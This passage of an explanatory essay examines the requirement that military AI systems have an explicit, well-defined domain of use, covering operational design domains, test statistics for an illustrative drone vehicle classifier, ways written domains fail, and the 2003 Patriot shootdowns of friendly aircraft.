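# Requiring a defined domain of use for military AI, and the limits of the requirement

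## What is a domain of use, and where did the requirement come from?

A domain of use is the set of tasks, conditions and purposes for which an armed force tests and approves an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, the domain of a program that finds trucks in aerial photographs might be daylight images from one type of camera, taken over open country and used by analysts who check each result. Using the program on night photographs or letting it choose targets would fall outside that domain. Makers of self-driving cars call a similar list of operating conditions an operational design domain (ODD).

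The military requirement goes back to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. In July 2018, the US Department of Defense had asked the Board, an independent committee that advises the Department's leaders, for principles on the ethical use of AI. Over 15 months, the Board held public listening sessions and expert round tables, tested its draft on realistic scenarios, and collected almost 200 pages of public comment. Its five principles, which cover both combat and non-combat systems, are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board does not speak for the Department, which would decide whether to adopt them.

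### The wording of 2019

The Defense Innovation Board included the requirement under "reliable" in its *AI Principles*, writing that each of the Department of Defense's AI systems should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". The Department should test and assure each system's safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life cycle. The Board's glossary doesn't define "domain of use", so the meaning has to come from the longer explanation in the supporting document.

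An explicit domain is a written one. The Board wanted developers to record their assumptions about the operating environment, the platform and its sensors, the data and the algorithm, because testers cannot check assumptions that nobody has stated. A written domain also guards against what the Board called off-label use, in which a unit uses a model for a job it wasn't built for. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for an illness that regulators haven't approved it to treat. For some systems, the Board suggested recording each use and its purpose.

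The Board did not say how precise a domain must be to count as well-defined. A natural reading is that two people who read the description should agree on whether a given situation falls inside the domain. "Open country" would often fail that test, and a stated limit on tree cover would come closer to passing.

A domain includes the surrounding conditions as well as the job. The Defense Innovation Board shows this in another passage, where it asks that AI systems be able to detect when they "shift outside of their intended domain of use". A system that is still doing its assigned job can shift outside its domain only if the domain includes those conditions.

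The rest of the principle concerns evidence about a system's safety (the absence of unintended harm), security (resistance to tampering and attack) and robustness (the ability to keep working when inputs or conditions differ from those expected). Tests supply this evidence, and assurance is the justified confidence drawn from it. Engineers often set it out as an assurance case, which consists of a claim that the system is acceptable for a use, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. The Board let the amount of assurance vary with the stakes. Where no life, well-being or property is at risk, it wrote, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". The life cycle runs from data collection through deployment to maintenance, so one examination before purchase does not satisfy the principle. New data and software updates can change what a system does after it has passed that examination.

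### From a domain to "uses"

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020, with changes. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department's AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and their "safety, security, and effectiveness" will be subject to testing and assurance "within those defined uses". The adopted version replaced "should" with the firmer "will", "domain of use" with "uses", and "robustness" with "effectiveness".

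Nobody seems to have explained this rewording at the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to lead the principles' implementation. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language appropriate to the Department, and said "the spirit and intent" had survived. The article discussed the changes to "traceable" and "governable" but not the change to "reliable". Its list of the principles cut "reliable" off after the word "testing", which omitted the link between the tests and the defined uses. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the two lists as "just about identical".

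Any account of the change's practical effect is therefore interpretation. A use, in the ordinary sense, is a job, such as finding vehicles in drone video, and a domain is the job together with its circumstances. Suppose testers try a vehicle finder over desert in summer, and a unit then flies it over a snowbound forest. The use is the same, but the domain is not, and the error rate may be much higher. Under the Board's wording, the unit has gone beyond the conditions for which the tests are valid, but under the Department's wording it can argue that it has not, unless the definition of the use includes terrain and season.

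A second difference between uses and domains matters more for systems that run by themselves. A use changes when a person decides to do something else with the system, but conditions can move outside a domain without anyone making a decision, as when fog comes in or the enemy repaints its trucks. A list of permitted purposes might satisfy a rule about uses, but a rule about domains also requires developers to state limits that an instrument or an operator could monitor.

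A system can also be effective without being robust. A tester can establish effectiveness by counting successes under typical conditions, but testing robustness requires varying the conditions or attacking the inputs. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 ordinary images correctly and fails on every image an enemy has doctored is effective on ordinary images but not robust.

In practice, the gap may be smaller than this suggests. "Well-defined" could be read to include the missing conditions. American operational testing also already aims at realistic settings, so an evaluator who measures effectiveness honestly has to ask where, and against whom, the system is effective. Still, the 2020 wording relies on whoever writes the definition to specify those conditions. The choice of word matters again for later rules and contracts.

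### How a trained model differs from programmed software

The Department had tested software for decades before 2019. AI is a special case because of how engineers produce a trained model.

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules. If an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up, sound the alarm. A tester can read that rule, find its boundary and try values on either side. Machine learning, which the Defense Innovation Board defined as the capability of machines to learn from data "without being explicitly programmed", works differently. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer then alters the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In supervised learning each example pairs an input *x* with a right answer *y*, and training looks for parameters θ that make the average error small:

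(1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ )

Here *f*θ(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output for example *i*, *L* measures how far that output is from the right answer, and *n* is the number of examples. The sum includes only the examples that the engineers collected. A low average is good evidence that the model will be accurate on new inputs that resemble those examples, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on other inputs.

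A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it encounters in operation, as with the vehicle finder over the snowbound forest. Testers usually can't find the point where a model stops being dependable by looking in its code, and its mistakes can be strange. The Board noted that an image classifier may confuse things as different as a turtle and a rifle, which a small child can tell apart. In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, the philosopher Seth Lazar contrasted AI systems with a lift, a closed system whose representation of the world leaves no room for uncertainty. AI systems work with probabilities, and in his view neither their designers nor their operators can ever wholly predict them.

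It also matters whether the model keeps learning after deployment. Developers "freeze" some models beforehand, so that their parameters stay as they were during testing. Others continue to learn during operation, which the Board calls online learning. A frozen model in use is the same model that was tested, but an online learner may have changed since its tests.

In test and evaluation, testing means measuring the characteristics of a thing "under identified conditions", according to the Defense Innovation Board's glossary. Evaluation is a reasoned judgment of what the results mean, using criteria that engineers or users have set. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the user's operational need, in the most realistic environment achievable. All of this work requires someone to describe the conditions and criteria first, and the conditions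 come from the domain of use.

### Kinds of system

How hard that description is to write depends a good deal on the system. An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The best-known military case is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video. Someone testing a classifier usually has an independent standard for telling right outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. The standard might be a trained analyst's reading of the picture, or someone's knowledge of what was on the ground that day.

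A decision support system analyses information or proposes actions for a commander, who makes the decision. Its output might be an estimate of where an enemy force is heading, or a plan for dividing aircraft among missions. There is often no picture to check the output against. Lazar thought that having a person decide whether to act on the output reduced the risk, but he warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to automated systems.

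In 2012, the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Defense Innovation Board distinguished autonomy from AI. Pave Tiger, an anti-radar drone that the US Air Force cancelled in 1984, would have met the Pentagon's definition without any AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a vessel for hunting submarines, can carry AI but is unarmed.

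The Board's glossary has no entry for a general-purpose model, which is a model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, are the main example. The same model can summarise a report, translate an intercept, write code or draft a plan of attack, depending on the user's request. An agent is a model joined to tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps. It may search a database, run a program, read the result and choose its next step accordingly, so its own actions create some of the conditions it meets.

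One of these kinds of system can be part of another. A classifier may be a component of an autonomous weapon, and a general-purpose model may supply the text in a decision support system. Naming the kind of system is therefore not enough to determine what its domain of use has to contain.

### The Board's reasons, and what it conceded

The Defense Innovation Board's first reason was that the Department has long tested what it fields, with extra programmes for high-risk areas such as nuclear weapons, and the Board thought AI should be no exception. It also expected AI to spread from office software to weapons, and to fail in surprising ways, above all in an "open world" where conditions change and nobody controls them. Developers were getting better at adapting a model built for one task to another, which made it more urgent to know who was reusing which model, and for what. Brookings' *Assessing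 ethical AI principles in defense* took the Board's chief concern to be an AI weapon that does not perform as intended, for example by attacking targets the military had not approved or by leaving the area of use its designers had in mind. That is a fair reading of the passages on weapons, but the principle covers more than weapons, and the Board thought that most systems combining AI with autonomy would have nothing to do with lethal force.

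In the same document, the Board admitted that traditional test methods are insufficient for systems that are non-deterministic, high-dimensional or continually learning, partly because defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult". High-dimensional means that each input consists of very many numbers. For a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, there are 256 to the power of 10,000 possible images, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No one can list all the inputs that belong to the domain, so a developer has to describe them in words such as "vehicles in open country", which do not specify exactly which arrays of pixels are included.

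Continual learning adds another problem, because the system keeps changing after it is tested. The Board concluded that such systems must also be verified while they run, and that this could have substantial policy implications for systems that need a weapons review. It did not elaborate, but one implication is that a reviewer who approves a weapon before its first use would do so without part of the evidence. Frozen models, which no longer learn, are easier to verify. The Board judged that they also need new techniques, but that some form of verification is possible.

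The Defense Innovation Board conceded that predictive systems that feed decision aids may have no ground truth, meaning no known right answer to compare an output with. For example, a system might give a 70 per cent chance that a convoy will take the northern road. If the commander blocks the road and the convoy turns back, nobody will learn which way it would have gone. Even if it had gone north, one convoy could not show that 70 was a better figure than 50. The Board added that checking the stream of new data that goes into such a system may also be infeasible.

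The last admission concerns systems that work together. The Board wanted testers to examine the whole assembly, including what happens when one part fails, but wrote that this "may in fact be impossible" because the state space, the set of all situations the combined system could be in, is too large to test, model or simulate. Ten components with ten relevant states each can combine in ten billion ways, not counting variations in the weather or the enemy.

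These difficulties relate to the domain in different ways. A missing ground truth and an enormous state space make testing difficult, but a domain can be perfectly clear even when nobody can tell good outputs from bad ones inside it. If nobody can define the domain, testers do not know which tests to run, and the second half of the principle cannot be applied.

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, helped the Board assess the testing tools available at the time. In an appendix to the supporting document, MITRE concluded that the Department lacked tools for validating machine-learning models. Object classifiers and AI assistants had received the most attention, while many other capabilities under development had minimal test support or none. Large, relevant data sets would be hard to obtain because the Department does not control all aspects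 of the environments it operates in. Nor could it test new models on live users, as companies do, without exposing troops to unnecessary risk. This assessment describes 2019, and more money could improve the test tools, but it would not reduce the size of a state space.

The Board admitted many problems with the requirement but could still recommend it, because it offered the principles as a goal for the Department to set. It wrote that no organisation could claim to have solved all the challenges in them. It also planned for failure by including the principle "governable", which is partly meant for systems that leave their domain.

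### A description written in advance

Someone has to describe a domain of use before the system operates in it. But much of the value armed forces hope to get from AI lies in solving problems that people have not met before or cannot solve in time, and those are hard to describe in advance.

Documents from the period show this hope. One of the working definitions of AI in the US defence authorisation act for 2019 covers systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". The Defense Innovation Board quoted it and objected that it seemed to conflate AI with autonomy, but Congress plainly had unpredictable circumstances in view. Shanahan told reporters in August 2019 that he did not have hours or days to make decisions, and that AI might be useful in "seconds and microseconds". Six months later, in a briefing on the adopted principles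 covered in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, he said he expected the complexity and speed of warfare to change as the force took up AI. Lazar observed that people were using AI for many decisions that nobody could make before. The Board also said that existing decision support systems make recommendations that are effective but "appear unorthodox to humans".

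Each of these hopes creates a different problem for the requirement. If the situation is new, the written conditions may not cover it. If the situation is familiar and the answer is new, the conditions may still hold, but the tester's idea of a right answer may be out of date. Speed doesn't change either problem, but it removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

Morgan Dwyer, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, raised an early version of the worry in 2019, before the Department had adopted anything. She thought the principles were good but hard to implement. In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, she argued that defining requirements and testing against them "currently require some level of certainty and predictability". A buyer states what a system must do and a tester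 later checks that it does, and both need someone to have foreseen the situations that matter. Dwyer left open how engineering methods should change to cope with the uncertainty of AI. Her piece is a short commentary with no case studies, but the point hardly depends on any, since it follows from what a requirement is. The phrase "some level" is important because testers have never needed complete foresight, and the dispute is about how little they can manage with.

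Dwyer was also concerned about pace. Congress had opened routes for rapid prototyping that bypass traditional oversight. In an earlier study of defence software, the Board itself had encouraged the Department to maximise speed and to work from lists of desired features instead of strict requirements. An explicit, well-defined domain of use looks a lot like a strict requirement. Dwyer asked whether the Department should treat the principles as binding or as features that a project team could trade against others, and she did not claim to know the answer.

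The Defense Innovation Board gave a partial reply in its supporting document, writing that test planners would have to stop relying on one master plan and adopt a more flexible approach, with tests in sequence throughout a system's life. A domain could then grow in steps, each with its own evidence. This helps less with a system meant to handle a situation that none of the steps has covered.

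## How is a domain written down, and what does testing inside it prove?

The Defense Innovation Board asked for a well-defined domain of use but did not say how to write one down. Makers of self-driving cars already had a way to do this, the operational design domain (ODD). They give each condition a range and count the system as inside its domain only while every condition is within range.

### The operational design domain

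The term "operational design domain" spread through J3016, a standard vocabulary of driving automation that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The first version used the term "driving modes". The 2016 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of the same uses. The association later advised against "driving mode" altogether because the phrase leaves out many of the conditions that matter.

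In the 2021 edition of its J3016 standard, SAE International defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is designed to work. These can include weather, geography, time of day and road features such as lane markings. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All of these limits apply at once, so the vehicle is outside its ODD if it drives at 30 miles per hour on the base at noon.

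A system's domain depends on its job. ASAM, which develops standards for the car industry, gives two examples. The ODD of a low-speed shuttle may include city streets with pedestrians and cyclists, but only on predefined routes. The ODD of a motorway driving system may be four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. Neither domain contains the other, so a buyer can learn little about the motorway system from evidence about the shuttle.

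J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. The International Organization for Standardization has since published *Road Vehicles*, a standard with rules for the categories and format of an ODD. The University of York says a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer can't demonstrate enough safety within the conditions, York advises that those conditions may need to be restricted further. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending ODDs from vehicles to AI systems in general.

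### A vehicle finder for drones

Car engineers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the data an aircraft's model will receive. They list the parameters that describe the data, the allowed values of each, and, where it matters, how often those values occur. They sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as rain or brightness, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude, describe the aircraft's behaviour, and health parameters describe worn or broken parts.

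The table applies this approach to an imaginary classifier that finds military vehicles in drone images. The figures are illustrative.

| Parameter | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | How the crew can check it in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 300 to 1,500 metres above the ground | Lower or higher | Altimeter and terrain map |
| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Dusk, dawn, night | Clock and position |
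| Weather | Visibility of 5 kilometres or more, nothing falling | Fog, rain, snowfall | Weather report and the image itself |
| Terrain | Desert, grass and farmland with under 20 per cent tree cover | Forest, towns, ground under snow | Map, if it is up to date |
| Sensor | One model of daylight camera, undamaged | Infrared, other cameras, a scratched lens | Maintenance record and self-test |
| Vehicle types | Twenty listed types of truck and armoured vehicle | New or heavily modified types | Only by recognising the vehicle |
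| Camouflage | Paint only | Nets, branches, decoys | Often impossible |
| Jamming | Under 1 per cent of video frames lost | Heavier losses | Link monitor |

A parameter belongs in the list if a change in it could change the error rate. Finding all these parameters is the hard part, and Kaakai and colleagues noted that aviation standards did not yet contain a rigorous process for developing and validating such a domain.

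As the last column shows, the crew can check the altitude and the light because the drone carries an altimeter and a clock, but it has no such check for camouflage. If the program misses a truck under a net, the crew sees an empty field and has no reason to think the flight has left the domain.

Separate ranges are not enough, because some values cause trouble only in combination. With a fixed lens, a truck that spans 100 pixels from 300 metres spans only 20 from 1,500. The program may work with 20 pixels at noon but not when the sun is low. The developers would then add a joint limit, for example that at distances over 1,000 metres the sun must be at least 25 degrees above the horizon. The eight ranges form an eight-dimensional box, and the joint limits remove parts of it.

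Some combinations of values within a domain's stated ranges never occur in practice. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft starting its take-off at 15,000 feet, which is higher than any runway. Testers can leave out such combinations, but they need a reason. Combinations that are merely rare still belong to the domain.

### Subsystems, exits and fallbacks

Each of a drone's many subsystems needs its own part of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues use an imaginary aircraft to show how the domain narrows from the whole aircraft to a single model. The aircraft has a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which it may fly. A component that helps with take-off covers only a small part of this envelope, from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet and up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound). The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level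 to train the model inside the component on them, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The software around the model must then detect a take-off below sea level, keep those data from reaching the model, and use some other function.

The imaginary drone needs the same arrangement. It may be able to fly at night and at 5,000 metres, although the domain of its vehicle-finding classifier includes neither. The software around the classifier should send night images straight to an analyst, without labels. If the developers forget this step, the classifier will label the night images, because it produces an output for any array of pixels of the right size.

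An ODD also needs an exit condition, which defines when the system has left the domain, and a fallback, which is what happens next. In a self-driving car, either a person takes over or the car brings itself to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, where the system drives but relies on a person as its fallback, it must keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the person to take over. A brief lapse in the domain's conditions may not count as an exit. For example, a car that depends on visible lane lines may continue over a short faded stretch by using a map and following the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay faded, it must alert the person to take over.

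The vehicle finder's developers might specify that its approved use ends after ten seconds of rain, and that the screen then shows the analyst plain video. A person or an automatic check must still detect the rain. Automatic checks like this are called out-of-domain detection.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers now show the classifier 300 images drawn at random from inside the domain. They count a trial as a failure if the classifier misses a vehicle or marks something that isn't one. The classifier passes all 300. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a classifier that fails on one image in 1,000 would pass such a test about three times in four.

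The result does limit how bad the program can plausibly be. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the testers look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would end without a failure. The 95 per cent describes how the method performs over many campaigns, not the probability that this classifier is good enough.

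If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A bound of one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million requires about three million. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Demanding a perfect score is cheap but harsh. A classifier that truly fails on one image in 200 is twice as good as a 1 per cent limit requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 images without a failure. Testers can tolerate some failures if they run more trials. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for the number needed:

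*n* ≥ ( *z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) )² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest failure rate the customer will accept and *p* is the rate the developers expect. α is the risk of rejecting a good system, β is the risk of accepting a bad one, and the *z* values come from tables of the normal distribution. With *p*₀ at 1 per cent, *p* at 0.5 per cent and both risks at 5 per cent, the testers need about 3,130 images.

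All of these figures concern the inside of the domain. Suppose that 10 per cent of the images in real use come from outside it, where nobody has any evidence. The failure rate there could be as high as 100 per cent, so the overall bound becomes:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More testing inside the domain would hardly lower the bound on the program's overall failure rate. With 10 per cent of use outside the domain, the bound would still be 10 per cent even if we knew the program never failed inside it. Cutting that share to 1 per cent would lower the bound to about 2 per cent, so the money may be better spent on keeping the program within its domain, or on switching it off elsewhere.

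The figure of 100 per cent is probably too high, since a program that works in clear air is unlikely to fail on every image taken in drizzle. But using a lower figure requires evidence of how the program performs in drizzle, and collecting that evidence is the first step towards adding drizzle to the domain.

### Independent trials, drawn as use will be

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not make another more likely. Video easily breaks this assumption. At 30 frames a second, 300 frames cover ten seconds of one flight over one field. The light, the ground and the vehicles are the same throughout, so a program that succeeds on the first frame will probably succeed on the rest. The clip is closer to one trial than to 300. The testers need images from separate flights, on different days and in different places.

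It also assumes that the test images come in the same proportions as the images the system will meet in real use. Wiesbrock, who works at a Berlin engineering company, illustrates this with a program that correctly identifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 per cent, even though both have marked every picture correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program would be right 90.7 per cent of the time for a customer there.

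The same thing can happen to the vehicle finder if the test images come mostly from a desert range and the unit deploys over farmland. Both kinds of ground are in the table, and the program would stay inside its domain, but the test result would still be wrong for that unit.

Wiesbrock's solution is to add probabilities to the written domain. If each of the eight parameters has five levels, there are 390,625 combinations, too many to estimate the frequency of each directly. Engineers instead estimate how often each level occurs by itself, which takes 40 numbers, and then describe how the parameters depend on each other, for example that fog is more common when the sun is low. An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases from the resulting distribution. If they already have test results in the wrong proportions, they can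 reweight them, provided that the results include examples of every class that occurs in use. They must then recalculate the confidence level.

Wiesbrock works the method out for driverless trains. Railways suit it well because their operators can collect weather records and know where the tracks and signals are. He argues that even rough probabilities are much better than none, citing his earlier experiments on a simple example. An armed force preparing for a future war has no record of how often the enemy will put nets over its trucks. Planners can borrow figures from exercises or earlier wars, but the bound of 1 per cent then applies only to a war that resembles them.

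The test results also rest on the assumption that the program in use is the same one that was tested, which rules out learning after deployment. A further assumption is that the test oracle, here an analyst's reading of each image, is more reliable than the program. If the analysts misread 2 per cent of the images, their test can't establish a failure rate of 1 per cent.

### The cost of a broad domain

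A low average failure rate may hide a very high one in particular conditions. Suppose that half a per cent of the images show painted trucks from high up under a low sun, and that the program misses all of these trucks. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall failure rate is half a per cent, which is within the 1 per cent limit. A random set of 300 images also has a 22 per cent chance of containing no such truck.

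Wiesbrock describes a similar case on the railway. A system is allowed to miss a person on the tracks no more than once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. He concludes that the system should have to meet the limit for each group separately, and that testers should show that it does.

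For the drone, applying the limit to every combination of conditions is very expensive. Eight parameters at five levels each give 5⁸ combinations, which is 390,625. If the testers want a bound of 1 per cent for each of them, they need 300 clean trials per combination:

390,625 × 300 = 117,187,500

Running about 117 million trials at one image a second, day and night, would take more than three and a half years. Collecting the images would take even more work, because someone has to fly the drone in each set of conditions, put the right vehicles on the ground and label the pictures. A ninth parameter with five levels would multiply the number of trials by five again.

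A force needs only 300 representative trials to bound the average failure rate, however broad the domain is. It needs the 117 million trials to get the same bound for every combination of conditions in the domain. Most buyers will want something in between, such as separate bounds for the few combinations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Equivalence classes and combinations

Testers reduce the number of trials by grouping conditions into equivalence classes. They put two conditions in the same class when they expect the program to behave alike in both, and then sample from the class as a whole. If they can reduce each of the eight parameters from five levels to two classes, 256 combinations remain, and running 300 trials of each makes 76,800 trials in total.

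The saving depends on the classes being uniform, so Wiesbrock recommends dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, and advises making the model as fine-grained as possible.

Trained models pose a deeper problem because they have no written rule to guide how testers group conditions. Testers group conditions that look alike to people, but the program may be responding to something else. For example, testers might class both ploughed and unploughed fields as "farmland", while the program mistakes furrows for the tracks of armoured vehicles.

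Combinatorial testing, also called *t*-way testing, reduces the number of trials in a different way. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each parameter must appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. For example, the test set must include low sun with high altitude, low sun with farmland, and high altitude with farmland, but it need not include all three together.

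The number of tests falls sharply because each test covers many pairs at once. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) gives the number of combinations of size *t* in a case with *k* factors as "*k* choose *t*". Eight parameters therefore form 28 pairs. If each parameter has five levels, each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 700 in total. Each test covers 28 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. Covering triples takes at least 125. Actual test sets are usually somewhat larger because some combinations get repeated, but they are still far smaller than the 390,625 tests needed to cover every combination of all eight parameters.

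This assumes that failures come from a few conditions acting together, an assumption with some support in ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of failures. Such tests can still miss a fault that needs five conditions at once, so testers usually add random tests.

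It is less clear whether the 90 per cent figure carries over to trained models. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* refers to work in which data sets with greater coverage led to better models, but other researchers have criticised the use of coverage measures for deep learning. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as altitude into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, and a failure may depend on where they set the boundaries.

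Wiesbrock's main objection is that a combinatorial test set ignores how common each condition is. Pairwise testing gives rare combinations about as much weight as everyday ones, so a 96 per cent success rate on such a set does not estimate the success rate in use. A pair may also count as covered after a single trial, which a program that fails half the time in those conditions has an even chance of passing. Even if 25 trials without a failure had been a random sample, they would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11 per cent.

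The objection is right about failure rates, but pairwise tests are still useful for finding faults. Most trials in a random sample cover common conditions, so the sample may never include the unusual combination that makes the program fail. Pairwise tests reach many such combinations quickly. A sensible test plan would use them to find weaknesses, then use a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate of the corrected program.

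### How a written domain can fail

Some domains are too vague to test. Even SAE International's examples include driving "under fair weather conditions", which is clear enough to explain the term, but two testers would disagree about whether it covers light drizzle. The table's limit of 5 kilometres' visibility is better, though it doesn't specify whether visibility is measured at the ground station or at the drone's altitude. A tester who finds such a gap should send the domain back to whoever wrote it, because testers who fill the gap privately are no longer testing the domain they were given.

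A domain can also be precise but too narrow to be useful. If each of the eight conditions holds on 90 per cent of flights, independently of the others, all eight hold on only 43 per cent. York's advice to add restrictions when safety is hard to demonstrate can therefore make a system easier to approve but harder to use. A unit whose program is out of bounds on most flights will be tempted to run it anyway, and the evidence does not cover that use. Kaakai and colleagues' aircraft has a milder version of this problem. Its take-off component covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavier aircraft such as cargo planes often exceed during take-off. Its makers must either exclude cargo planes or extend the range and gather the extra data.

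The hardest failure to notice is a parameter missing from the written domain. The table above, for example, limits the drone's altitude but not the angle of its camera. If every training image came from a camera pointing straight down, the program learned what trucks look like only from above. A crew that tilts the camera will show the program the sides of trucks while still meeting every limit in the table.

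Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" when they fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if it included another parameter. Their example is a take-off model that accounts for altitude and airspeed but not air temperature. In warmer air, the same Mach number can require a different response, and the model gives the wrong one. They point out that automatic monitoring may not catch this, because engineers who knew how to detect the difference would already have put it in the domain. Monitoring can sometimes catch the effect, for instance when the vehicle finder reports 400 tanks in one small field. Otherwise, people find the missing parameter by testing, reviewing the domain, or checking records of actual use.

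Errors in the data can also hide an exit from the domain. If a drone at 900 feet (about 274 metres) reports its altitude in feet to software that expects metres, it will appear to be at 900 metres, well inside the domain, when it is actually outside.

Finally, the person using the system may not know its domain, even if the domain is correctly documented. SAE International expects makers to communicate a system's limits to its users, for example in an owner's manual. In an armed force, the officer who accepts the document and the analyst who watches the video are likely to be different people. The analyst sees boxes drawn around vehicles and may never have heard of the 10-degree limit on the sun. The software can compare altitude, light and jamming readings with the limits and show a warning. The analyst's training has to cover camouflage and new vehicle types, because no instrument on the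 drone measures them.

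## What happens when conditions leave the domain?

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer sorts them into types such as aircraft and missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors at the hostile ones. The computer used criteria that people had programmed, so the mismatch between design and use described below did not depend on machine learning.

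### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its task force's classified report on Patriot. The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under their protection, and the task force judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

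The task force found the aircraft losses harder to explain, because each followed a complex chain of failures. One shortfall was that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software seemed "a poor match to the conditions". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The task force thought heavy missile attacks would call for such a design. But over 30 days, the batteries had nine missile engagements while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so friendly objects outnumbered hostile ones by more than 4,000 to 1.

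The batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Their error rate per engagement was much higher. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriots, two of which (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army general.

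The gap between the two rates comes from the mix of missiles and friendly flights. Suppose Patriot mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, whatever else is in the sky. In a war with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it would shoot down 0.05 friendly aircraft on average, and nearly every engagement would be correct. An error rate that does little harm in the war the designers expected can do serious harm in a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

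The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" challenge. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. It also didn't reply to the challenge, because its identification equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

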